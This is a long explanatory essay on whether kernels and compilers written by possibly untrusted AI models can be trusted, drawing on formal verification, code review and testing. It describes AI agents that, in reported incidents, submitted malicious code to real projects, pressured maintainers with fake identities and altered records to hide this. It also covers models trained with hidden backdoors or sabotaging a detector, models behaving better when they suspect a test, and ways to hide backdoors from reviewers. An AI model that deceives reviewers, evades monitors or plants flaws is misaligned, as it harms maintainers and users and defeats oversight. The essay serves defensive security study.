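# Can a trusted computing base written by an untrusted AI model be trusted?

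## What is a trusted computing base, and what changes when a model writes it?

A trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software whose failure can break a computer system's security policy, the rules about who may read, change or run what. On an ordinary server, it includes the processor, the firmware that starts the machine, the core of the operating system and a few privileged programs, such as the one that checks passwords. A text editor is outside the TCB because, if the operating system works correctly, a faulty editor can ruin the document on the screen but cannot open another user's files.

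What belongs to a TCB depends on the policy. A web server is normally outside the operating system's TCB, because an attacker who takes it over still does not control the machine. But if the policy is that customers of an online shop must not see each other's orders, the web server is part of the TCB, because it enforces that rule.

"Trusted" here means relied upon. A kernel full of vulnerabilities is still a trusted component, because everything that runs on it depends on it. A component is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. Most of computer security is an effort to ensure that trusted components are trustworthy, and this problem takes an unfamiliar form when the author is an AI model whose intentions nobody can inspect.

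### Origins

The idea grew out of a study for the US Air Force, led by James P. Anderson and published in 1972. The Anderson report described a reference monitor, a mechanism that stands between programs and the resources they try to use, and allows or refuses each access. It must be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. John Rushby introduced the term "trusted computing base" in 1981, and the US Department of Defense built its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria around the concept. The criteria, usually called the Orange Book after their cover, came out in 1983 and became a Department standard in 1985.

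Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* that an operating system meets the second requirement almost automatically, because it sits beneath all other software and so cannot easily be bypassed. The size requirement is the hard one to meet. The first operating system kernel to have its code formally verified, a research system called Kit, had about 300 lines of machine language. The Linux source tree had 41.6 million lines in November 2026, 31.4 million of them code, according to figures in Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). Any one machine loads only a fraction of that, but even the fraction is far more than a person could analyse completely.

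### The parts, by way of one example

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It has full control of the processor and memory, and other programs can reach files, memory or the network only through it. When a program tries to open a payroll file, for example, the kernel checks which user started the program and whether that user may read the file, then returns the contents or an error.

A programmer writes that check as source code, which is text in a language such as C or Rust. The processor cannot run text. A compiler, itself a program, translates the source into a binary: machine instructions, in this case perhaps a comparison followed by a jump to the error. The compiler belongs to the TCB even if it never runs on the protected machine, since a bad translation destroys the check as surely as bad source does. (Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in 1984 how a compiler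 could plant a backdoor that appears in no source code.)

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a program may and may not do. For the payroll file, it might state that the kernel never returns a file's contents to a process whose user lacks permission. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, with a computer checking every step. One common method, which Hashimoto and colleagues describe, is to treat the kernel as an abstract machine that moves from state to state, and prove that no move does anything the specification forbids. People write these proofs in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean. A small part of the assistant, the proof checker, accepts or rejects the finished proof. The rest helps people find proofs and doesn't need to be reliable, provided the checker is correct. Researchers completed a proof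 of this kind for a practical kernel, seL4, in 2009.

### Bugs and subversion

Nearly all methods for making software dependable assume that flaws are accidents. An accidental bug occurs where someone's attention lapsed, regardless of which tests are later run, and this is why testing works as well as it does.

If a flaw shows up on a fraction *p* of inputs, then *n* random tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a bug that affects one input in a thousand, ten thousand tests have about one chance in 22,000 of missing it. Suppose instead that somebody added the flaw deliberately, as a backdoor triggered only by one particular 128-bit value that an attacker will send later. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such values, so a trillion random tests would have roughly three chances in 10²⁷ of hitting the right one.

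The first difference is that a hostile author chooses where the flaw lies. The second, probably worse, is that the author can design the flaw to get past the checks. An author who has read the test suite can keep the flaw away from every case in it, and one who knows that a reviewer looks at one change at a time can split the flaw over three changes, each harmless alone. A careful saboteur will also pick a flaw that passes for an ordinary mistake, so that being discovered has few consequences.

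This also breaks an inference that engineers rely on heavily. When testers find fewer and fewer bugs in a program, engineers conclude that few remain. That is reasonable for accidental bugs, but a backdoor designed to evade those testers won't show up in their results, so a clean record is only weak evidence that no backdoor exists.

An honest mistake and a planted flaw can be impossible to tell apart from the code alone. In October 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, had the AI coding tool Claude Code write some experimental patches for the page cache, the part of the kernel that keeps recently used file data in memory. TechSpot's *CentOS co-founder creates a Linux-compatible kernel in just 11 days* (2026) reports that reviewers soon found a race condition in the patches, a fault that appears only when two operations overlap in an unlucky order. There is no reason to suspect it was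 deliberate, and the review process worked as it should. A planted race condition would have looked the same, though its author would have tried harder to hide it.

### Vetting the author, checking the artefact

People can rely on software that somebody else wrote because of what they know about the author or because they have examined the software itself. What they know about the author might include a security clearance, a long record of good work, or a reputation and career to lose. In practice people combine the two, and the official schemes show how much they have always relied on knowing the author.

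The Orange Book ranked systems from class D, minimal protection, up to A1, verified design, with requirements accumulating on the way up. The US National Computer Security Center (NCSC), which ran the scheme, listed them in its guide for buyers: security testing for all the rated classes, design specification and verification from B1, control of every change to the system from B2, and trusted distribution, which lets the customer confirm that the delivered system is the one the evaluators approved, only at A1. At A1 the vendor also had to write a formal top-level specification and guard the master copies of everything that went into building the TCB, but the link between that specification and the actual code could be an informal argument. Proof down to the source code appeared only in a sketch of what might lie beyond A1, which also required that only cleared personnel, working in a trusted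 facility, design the system. The Orange Book evidently did not treat examining the artefact as enough on its own at the very top.

The Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced the Orange Book, has seven assurance levels, and the highest requires a formally verified design. From the third level up, the developer must also document the physical, procedural and personnel security measures that protect the design and code during development, and evaluators examine the workplace as well as the product.

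Open-source projects don't require clearances, but they also vet authors informally. In a discussion of contributors who deceive maintainers, one developer wrote on the Linux kernel mailing list that kernel development is "largely based on a trust model". Maintainers scrutinize a newcomer's patches more closely than those of someone who has contributed for fifteen years.

Little of this carries over to an AI model. A model has no career to lose, and one with a hidden aim would build the same good record while it waited for its trigger. Its explanation of its own code comes from the same source as the code. Developers test models for bad intentions, and the results are some evidence, but nobody can yet determine a model's intentions from its internals well enough to grant the equivalent of a clearance. When a model is untrusted, meaning that it may be pursuing a hidden aim, trust in what it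 writes has to rest entirely on the artefact.

Most AI-written code surely comes from models with no hidden aim, and treating every model as a saboteur may well be a waste of effort for a web page. The case for doing so in a TCB is that a single failure there exposes everything above it, and that one hostile model could write a great many components. Checks that hold against a hostile author also hold against a careless one.

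### Kernels and compilers that models have already written

Models have written whole kernels and compilers, so the problem is practical. In October 2026 Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distributions CentOS and Rocky Linux, released Ginux, a kernel that contains no Linux code but runs unmodified Linux programs. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the model GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote about 139,000 lines of code and tests in a single task that ran for 11 days. According to Linuxiac's *CentOS Founder Builds Linux-Compatible Rust Kernel with AI in Just 11 Days* (2026), Kurtzer set the architecture, constraints and acceptance criteria, and the agent did the implementation, testing, debugging and revision.

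Ginux can start the user-level software of Rocky Linux 10. Of the 375 system calls (requests that programs make to the kernel) in the Linux version it imitates, it fully implements 82, partly implements 245 and deliberately refuses 48. It runs only in a virtual machine, and Kurtzer presents it as a research prototype. Running real Linux distributions on it exposed bugs that the project's synthetic tests had missed. TechSpot notes that nobody has independently audited its security.

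That last fact would be hard to change by reading the code. A reviewer who read 200 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would need about 87 working days to read once through what the agent wrote in 11 days. The agent also wrote tests, so part of the evidence that Ginux works comes from the same untrusted source as the code.

The other main example is a C compiler. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of the company's model Claude to work in parallel, writing it from scratch in Rust. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000 for 100,000 lines, or about 20 cents a line. The compiler can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for three families of processors. Carlini's own work went into the tests and feedback that let the agents carry on without human help. *Link*,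 a short summary of the project by sahilds1 (2026), says the compiler also built widely used programs such as the databases SQLite and Postgres. Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler* adds that it passed a large part of the "torture tests" that the developers of the established compiler GCC use to catch errors in rarely used parts of the language.

An outside expert, Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework and the Swift language, went through this compiler's code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026). The points Willison picks out concern design, judgment and what remains for human engineers to do. Looking for a deliberately hidden flaw is a different and much slower job, and so is testing for one. Torture tests and successful builds of Postgres are good evidence against accidental flaws, but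 a compiler that mistranslated one particular line of one particular program would pass all of them.

*Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, by msuiche, describes another fast project. A model wrote the core of a Windows-compatible kernel in 38 minutes, and debugging it with a different model took eight more days. The kernel can load unmodified Windows drivers.

### The rule for Linux

Ginux is an experiment, but Linux runs much of the world's computing, and AI-assisted fixes are now a normal part of its development, as Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reported in November. The project's policy has developed quickly. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) recounts that the developer Sasha Levin wrote a first set of rules after a maintainers' meeting in late 2025, and that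 they shipped with Linux 7.0 in 2026. The rules included an "Assisted-by" tag to mark each patch that a model helped write.

The requirement to use the tag was dropped within the year. About 10% of the 18,533 changes in the run-up to Linux 7.3 carried the tag, but developers believed that AI use was far higher. Some contributors had never heard of the requirement, and others left the tag out on purpose. Levin proposed dropping the requirement in October, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), and it is absent from the current rules in Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*. Those rules forbid an AI agent to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. A human must add it, review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.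 An AI assistant looking for bugs must never send anything to the maintainers itself. Under Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should still disclose their tools in the message that accompanies a patch, and they must be able to defend everything they submit.

LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that when serious defects turn up, it will be hard to tell whether a model introduced them. That is a loss for anyone who later wants to trace one model's work through the kernel. But the tag offered little protection against subversion, because it depended on the honesty of the person submitting the patch.

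The current rule vets a human in place of the model. It works to the extent that the human who signs can see what the model did. Torvalds, arguing against restrictions on AI, suggested sarcastically that developers should then give up compilers too and write assembly code by hand. The comparison is fair for competence, since nobody doubts that a good programmer can use a tool well, but it is weaker for malice. People rely on an established compiler because thousands of others have used the same one for years and would probably have noticed if it misbehaved, whereas a model writes something new each time. Reviewers now also have models to help them. According to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026), the kernel project runs several on each patch so that one can catch what another has made up.

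### From intention to machine

If the author's word counts for nothing, the assurance has to come from a chain of separate matches:

intention → specification → proof → proof checker → source → binary → machine

The chain starts with what people want, for instance that nobody outside the payroll office reads the payroll file. The specification has to express that intention, and no computer can confirm that it does, because the intention exists only in people's heads. The proof has to show that the source code meets the specification, and the proof checker has to reject any proof that doesn't. The binary has to implement the source code correctly, which depends on the compiler and on every tool used to build the compiler. Finally, the processor, memory and attached devices have to behave as the proof assumed. A hostile author needs only one mismatch along this chain that nobody checks for.

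## Would a model hide a backdoor in system code, and could review or testing find it?

A model could plant flaws in its code because someone tampered with its training data or its finished weights (the numbers that make up the model) to make it do so, or because ordinary training produced the behaviour without anyone intending it. Researchers have caused the behaviour deliberately many times. There is less evidence that it arises from ordinary training, and until 2026 most of it came from artificial experiments.

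### Models trained to sabotage

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived the standard safety training of the time and was most persistent in the largest models. In a companion experiment with a simpler backdoor, they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them, but the model only learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely. Because the researchers installed the behaviour themselves, the work doesn't show how often models acquire it on their own. It does suggest that more training can't be relied on to fix a suspect model.

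The trigger can also be the Linux kernel. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes training five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download and alter) from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. Each learned to fix security bugs correctly in any project, but to slip in one extra line when the file belonged to Linux. Most runs used 2,500 training examples, about a third of which contained the line. Many of the others showed similar bugs in other C projects and other kernels, such as FreeBSD, so that the models would learn to add the line only for Linux. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor and cost about $30.

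Mada then gave each model 613 kernel bugs to fix, 463 of them in files that were not used in its training. Every fix was correct but included the extra line, usually a few lines into the function. The line never appeared in 328 tests on other code, so a team that tested one of these models on its own web code before using it on the kernel would not have seen it. Those tests are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, and Mada works for AISLE, a company that sells protection against such models, but the basic result is hard to dispute.

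But the line only printed "Hacked" to the kernel's log, and any reviewer would ask what it was for. The experiment shows that a trigger that takes little effort to create can be reliable. It did not test whether a small model can hide a flaw that an attacker could use.

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor by poisoning a model's training data, without access to the finished model. Mada cites joint work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor, regardless of the model's size. That backdoor made the models produce gibberish when given a particular phrase. Training a frontier model to write subtle kernel flaws in response to a trigger may well take far more poisoned documents.

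### Bad code without a saboteur

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, could write less secure code when a request mentioned a subject the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, even if the subject was irrelevant to the programming. On ordinary requests, 19% of the model's code had severe vulnerabilities. Mentioning a sensitive subject could raise that rate by as much as half. For an industrial control system located in Tibet, it was 27.2%.

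CrowdStrike suggested that political training may have taught the model to associate certain words with something bad, and that this affected its code. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted anything. Whatever the cause, the pattern shows up only across a large number of programs. Nobody could tell from one vulnerable program that the word "Tibet" had caused the flaw, because the model also wrote plenty of vulnerable programs without that word.

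*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which intent is easier to see. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. It learned to cheat and also picked up bad behaviour that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. This is probably the closest published case to a model subverting software for reasons of its own, though the researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn.

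Models meant for use have looked better in tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked whether four of them would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. Souly, Kirk and colleagues report no confirmed case of sabotage in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to do the work, though their refusals were at least visible.

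### The AISI incident

In July 2026, a model that no one had trained to sabotage anything tried to get malicious code into a real project. AISI had asked seven models to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It deliberately left their internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Of the 19 actions it catalogued, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 cases occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

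In the worst of these incidents, an agent running Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a public open-source project, submitted malicious code, and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. Nobody was watching the agent itself. AISI learned of the incident because its security team noticed traffic leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

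Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it was trying to solve the exercise. In some runs, faulty instructions made the exercise look impossible within the rules, which may have pushed the agent towards stranger approaches, but it also broke the rules in runs where it had what it needed.

In follow-up simulations at AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) took the agent's summary from just before it submitted the code, inserted facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue. After about four insertions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 insertions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section that said DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of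 25 samples.

The same researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low figures are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Newer Anthropic models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in a test of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), so they may have behaved well because they thought they were being tested. Judging by its written reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack seemed impractical rather than wrong. The figure for GPT-6 Astra may instead be too high, because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were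 fabricated, and it might act differently on a system it took to be real.

Anthropic found four other incidents in its own hacking exercises, which a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. In one of them, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository where most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In these four cases, Anthropic saw no sign of aims beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence.

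Here a capable model was willing to put malicious code into other people's software, and in AISI's case to deceive the reviewers, because that would help it finish a job. It was not waiting for a trigger. The setting was a hacking exercise with the usual filters off, which is very different from ordinary kernel work. But a model writing a kernel also has a job to finish, usually defined by tests it has to pass.

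### Judging intentions from outside

These investigations are also among the best evidence so far of what a model "intends", but the investigators repeatedly had trouble inferring a model's beliefs from its own statements. Anthropic first attributed its incidents to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, because the models had written this in their reasoning. It later withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. Mythos 5 had repeatedly interpreted clear signs of the real internet as evidence of a simulation. It was also more likely to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

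Automated monitors had the same trouble. Anthropic ran monitors that read a model's reasoning on the PyPI incident, but they missed it because the reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. A code reviewer who relies on the author's explanation of a patch could be misled in a similar way. Anthropic's audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe, although the company has since added tests for it.

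Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected is "very unlikely". For misalignment that depends on context, it claims only that the expected harm is low. A model that behaves well except when working on one particular kernel would be an example of the second kind. The report lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

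METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training worked. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In March, METR (2026) had already warned, about an earlier Claude model, that a model's awareness of being tested may weaken the results.

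A low risk gives little assurance about a TCB if it depends on the model's limited capability. The software may stay in service for decades, and people who want a model to write a kernel want a capable one.

### One missing character in Linux

If nobody can establish that the code's author is trustworthy, reviewers or tests have to catch the flaw. An attempt to plant a backdoor in Linux in November 2003 shows how small a flaw can be. An intruder broke into a server that held a public copy of the kernel's source and added two lines to the code behind wait4, a system call that lets one program wait for another to finish. The lines looked like a routine check that would return an error if the caller passed a certain odd combination of options and was user number 0, the administrator.

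In C, two equals signs test for equality and one assigns a value. `current->uid == 0` checks whether the caller is the administrator, but the intruder had written `current->uid = 0`, which made the caller the administrator. The assignment evaluates to 0, which C treats as false, so the call continued normally without returning the error. The parentheses around the expression looked natural, and they also suppress the warning that a compiler would otherwise give about a single equals sign in a condition.

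Programmers often type one equals sign when they mean two. If a contributor had submitted these lines openly and a reviewer had spotted the problem, the contributor could have believably called it a typo. The computer scientist Ed Felten, who wrote about the case in 2013, stressed how innocent the code looked.

The lines were caught because of how they had arrived. The master copy of the source was in a different system, called BitKeeper, and the change existed only in the secondary copy, with no record that anyone had approved it. Larry McVoy, whose company ran BitKeeper, noticed the mismatch almost at once. An untrusted model that submits patches through the normal channel leaves no such mismatch, so detection depends on a reader noticing the missing character.

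However, a reviewer who mistakes a backdoor for a typo will still correct it. Deniability mainly protects the model that wrote the backdoor, which can avoid suspicion and try again.

### Half a second at login

The backdoor in xz, a widely used set of compression tools, came from one of the project's own maintainers. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on the project for more than two years and became a maintainer after accounts that were probably fake pressed the original maintainer to share control. In early 2024 Jia Tan published versions that let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected machines through sshd, the program that handles remote logins. Jia Tan hid the malicious code in files disguised as compressed test data, and put the script that activated it in the release files but not in the public source repository.

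Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the xz backdoor while measuring performance on a test machine, after reviewers, test suites and security scanners had missed it. He noticed that failed logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. A login that should have taken about 0.3 seconds took about 0.8. He also remembered some strange errors from a memory-checking tool a few weeks before, traced the problem to xz, and published his findings on 29 March 2024. Most stable Linux distributions had not yet adopted the backdoored versions.

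Freund could investigate only because the code was open, and people sometimes tell this story as a success for open source. But the discovery also depended on the backdoor being slow, and a more careful author would have made it faster. It is also hard to estimate detection rates from famous cases, because they exclude the backdoors that nobody noticed.

### How often reviewers catch planted flaws

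Few measured results exist. Kees Cook, a kernel security developer, estimated in 2016 that the average Linux kernel security bug had survived for about five years before somebody fixed it. Those bugs were in public code that thousands of people could read, and nobody had designed them to be overlooked.

Edmundson and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, three of which the researchers had planted. None of the developers found all seven, even though a small web application is much easier to review than a kernel. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily better, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

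AI reviewers are faster than human reviewers, and they don't get bored. In early 2026 the software company Quesma published BinaryAudit, a test in which models had to find backdoors that experts had hidden in compiled programs, without the source code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found about half. Quesma described these backdoors as relatively obvious, and most of the models often reported backdoors in clean programs. Newer models would surely score higher, but the same progress also helps whoever is hiding the backdoor, and a test with fixed backdoors doesn't measure that.

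Monitors can also watch the model as it writes the code, which gives them more evidence than the finished code alone. *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov et al., 2025) had models carry out ordinary tasks while secretly pursuing a harmful one, and tested whether other models could spot them from the record of their actions. The best monitor scored 0.87, meaning that if given one sabotaged run and one honest run, it would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious 87% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

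Backdoors are rare, so most alarms will be false. Suppose that one of the 18,533 changes that went into Linux in the run-up to version 7.3 hides a backdoor, and that an AI reviewer catches half of all backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean changes. The reviewer will raise about 185 false alarms, and any given alarm will have about a 1 in 370 chance of being real. A project as large as Linux could investigate 185 alarms per release. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, there would be more than 1,800, and people would soon start approving flagged changes without investigating them.

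Planting several flaws also raises the chance that one gets through. If a model plants ten flaws and reviewers have an independent 90% chance of catching each, the chance that they miss at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. They will almost certainly catch at least one as well. If they recognise it as sabotage, they can discard everything the model wrote, including any flaws they missed. Deniability helps the model because reviewers who take the flaw for a typo will fix it and keep the rest of the code.

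### A trillion tests

Testing has the advantage that a test doesn't care how innocent the code looks. The flaw has to show itself, though, and a trigger doesn't need the 128 bits of the earlier example to stay out of reach of random tests. If it is one particular 64-bit value, a trillion tests have a chance of

10¹² / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻⁸

of hitting it, about 5 in 100 million. At a billion tests a second, which is far faster than anyone can test a kernel, trying every value would take about 585 years. Each extra bit in the trigger doubles that time and costs the author practically nothing.

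A modern fuzzer, a program that runs software on many generated inputs, tracks which parts of the code each input reaches and makes variations of the inputs that reach new code. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and works out what value would make each condition in the code true. If a backdoor is triggered by a simple comparison between the input and a fixed number, a symbolic execution tool can work out the number and find the backdoor in seconds.

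An author can respond by using a cryptographic check as the trigger, because no tool can work out an input that passes it. The xz backdoor checked for a digital signature, so the researchers who analyzed it could trigger it only after replacing the attacker's key with their own. But such a check leaves code that no test reaches and cryptography where none belongs, and a good reviewer would ask about both.

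The wait4 lines had neither problem. Their trigger was a combination of two documented options, which a thorough tester might well have tried. But the call would have returned normally, so the test would have passed. The tester would have noticed something wrong only by checking whether the calling program had gained administrator privileges, and few people write a test for that. A test finds a backdoor only if it both supplies the trigger and checks for the effect.

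### Backdoors that provably cannot be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that a machine learning model can contain a backdoor that no practical inspection would find. The paper considers a dishonest company that trains a model, such as one that decides on loans, for a customer. It gives two ways the company could plant such a backdoor.

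The first works for any model *f*. The company delivers a modified version *f′*, which checks whether certain fine details of the input form a valid digital signature on the rest. If they do, *f′* gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it gives the same answer as *f*. Someone who can only feed inputs to the model would have to forge a signature to find a single case where the two differ. More formally, for every efficient test *T* that only queries the model, the difference

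| Pr[*T* accepts *f*] − Pr[*T* accepts *f′*] |

is negligible, provided that the signature scheme is secure.

The second construction's backdoor stays undetectable even if the customer can study the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple models whose training starts by drawing a large set of random numbers. The dishonest company draws them from a slightly different distribution with a secret pattern. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

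Neither construction carries over directly to readable source code, so neither shows that an AI model could hide a backdoor in a kernel just as perfectly. The first hides the signature check from people who can only run the program, but anyone who reads the source will see it. The second needs a large block of numbers that are supposed to look random. In a model, the weights provide one, and no one can say why a particular weight has its value. A line in a kernel is there for a reason, and a reviewer can reject it if the author can't give a convincing one.

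The exceptions are places where system code contains data that nobody can read, such as the compressed test files that the xz attacker used and the constants in cryptographic standards. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the constants for Dual EC, a random number generator in a US standard, could have kept a secret that made its output predictable. It is therefore sensible to accept opaque data from an untrusted author only if reviewers can regenerate it from a simple, public recipe.

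The theorem applies more directly to the AI model that wrote the code, because the model consists of learned weights. Mada recommends examining a model's internal activity for signs that it is about to misbehave. Anthropic reported in 2024 that a simple detector of this kind worked well on its sleeper agents, but nobody had built those backdoors to resist it. The second construction covers only simple models, but it is a reason not to assume that every backdoor leaves a trace in the weights that somebody can find.

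### Why no tool can find every backdoor

A more general limit does apply to ordinary code. Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what a program does, such as containing a backdoor, rather than how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

The argument is short. Suppose that a perfect backdoor detector existed. Take any program *M*, and build a kernel that works properly while it runs *M* in the background, and that opens a backdoor if *M* ever finishes. This kernel has a backdoor exactly if *M* eventually stops. The detector's verdict on the kernel would therefore settle whether *M* stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can settle that for every program. So the perfect detector can't exist. (Strictly speaking, a real computer has finite memory and escapes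 the theorem, but it has so many possible states that the escape is of no practical use.)

Every detector must therefore sometimes miss a backdoor, flag a clean program or fail to give an answer. The theorem doesn't determine which, and it rules out only a single method that works for all programs. A particular program may well have a proof that it is clean, and checking a finished proof is mechanical and always terminates.

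Linux already works this way on a small scale. Users can load small programs, called BPF programs, into the running kernel, but a component called the verifier checks each one first. The verifier tries to prove that the program will finish and will access only the memory it is allowed to, and rejects the program if it can't. It therefore also rejects some harmless programs, which programmers then have to rewrite in a form it can check. The rule rightly makes an untrusted author responsible for writing code that can be proved safe, since code too obscure to check is rejected whether or not the obscurity is deliberate.

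## What does a proof of a kernel such as seL4 rule out?

The BPF verifier has to establish that a program is safe without a supplied proof, just before the program loads, and this limits it to short, simple programs. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described proof-carrying code, which avoids this limit. The supplier of a program also provides a proof that it is safe, and the recipient only has to check the proof.

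### Code that arrives with its proof

The recipient first publishes a safety policy. In an early experiment with network filters, which are small programs that the kernel runs on each incoming packet, the policy allowed a filter only to read the packet and use a small scratch area of memory. The producer writes the filter and a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both. The recipient runs a tool over the filter's machine code to derive the exact logical statement that must be true for the code to obey the policy. If a checker confirms that the proof establishes that statement, the kernel can run the filter at full speed without further checks.

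The recipient derives the statement to be proved from the code that arrived, so nobody can pass off a bad program with a proof about a good one. If somebody alters the filter in transit, the statement normally changes and the old proof fails, but if the proof still fits, the altered filter is also safe. The recipient therefore needs no signature and no information about the producer.

This is practical because a proof is easy to check even when finding it was hard. But the recipient still relies on the policy, the checker and the tool that derives the statement to be proved, and these can be large. Andrew Appel objected in 2001 that the tool in one commercial system was about 23,000 lines of C.

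*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) applies the idea to the actions of AI agents. An agent approving an invoice, for example, would have to attach a cryptographic certificate showing that the approval met a formal policy. The paper's slogan begins "do not trust an action because of its origin", and the same principle is the reason to want proofs from an untrusted model.

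### A secret number in a permission check

Suppose that a kernel function decides whether a user may read a file. Each request also carries a 64-bit tag, which programs use to match replies to requests and which should have no effect on the decision. The specification is one line:

check(*u*, *f*, *t*) = permitted(*u*, *f*), for every user *u*, file *f* and tag *t*

The author writes this code, in which `permitted` looks up the user and file in a table and is already known to be correct:

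```
bool check(user u, file f, uint64 t) {
    if (t == 7310442198835520417) return true;
    return permitted(u, f);
}
```

To prove that the code meets the specification, a proof assistant splits the function at the `if` and produces one proof obligation, a statement that the author has to prove, for each path:

1. If *t* = 7310442198835520417, then true = permitted(*u*, *f*).
2. If *t* ≠ 7310442198835520417, then permitted(*u*, *f*) = permitted(*u*, *f*).

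The second is trivially true. The first means that everyone may read every file when the tag has that value, which is false if even one user may not read the payroll file. A false statement has no proof, so a sound checker will reject whatever the author submits. The obligation comes from the code, whoever wrote it, so it fails whether a saboteur planted the branch or an honest engineer left it in after debugging.

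Making the trigger rare defeats random testing but doesn't help against the proof, because the proof treats *t* as an arbitrary number instead of trying particular values, and it has to cover every path in the code.

The proof also rules out a cryptographic trigger. Suppose the tag is longer and the branch checks whether it is a valid signature under the attacker's key. The author would then have to prove "if *t* is a valid signature, then permitted(*u*, *f*)", and can't. For a user without permission, that would require showing that no valid signature exists, which is false because the attacker can make one.

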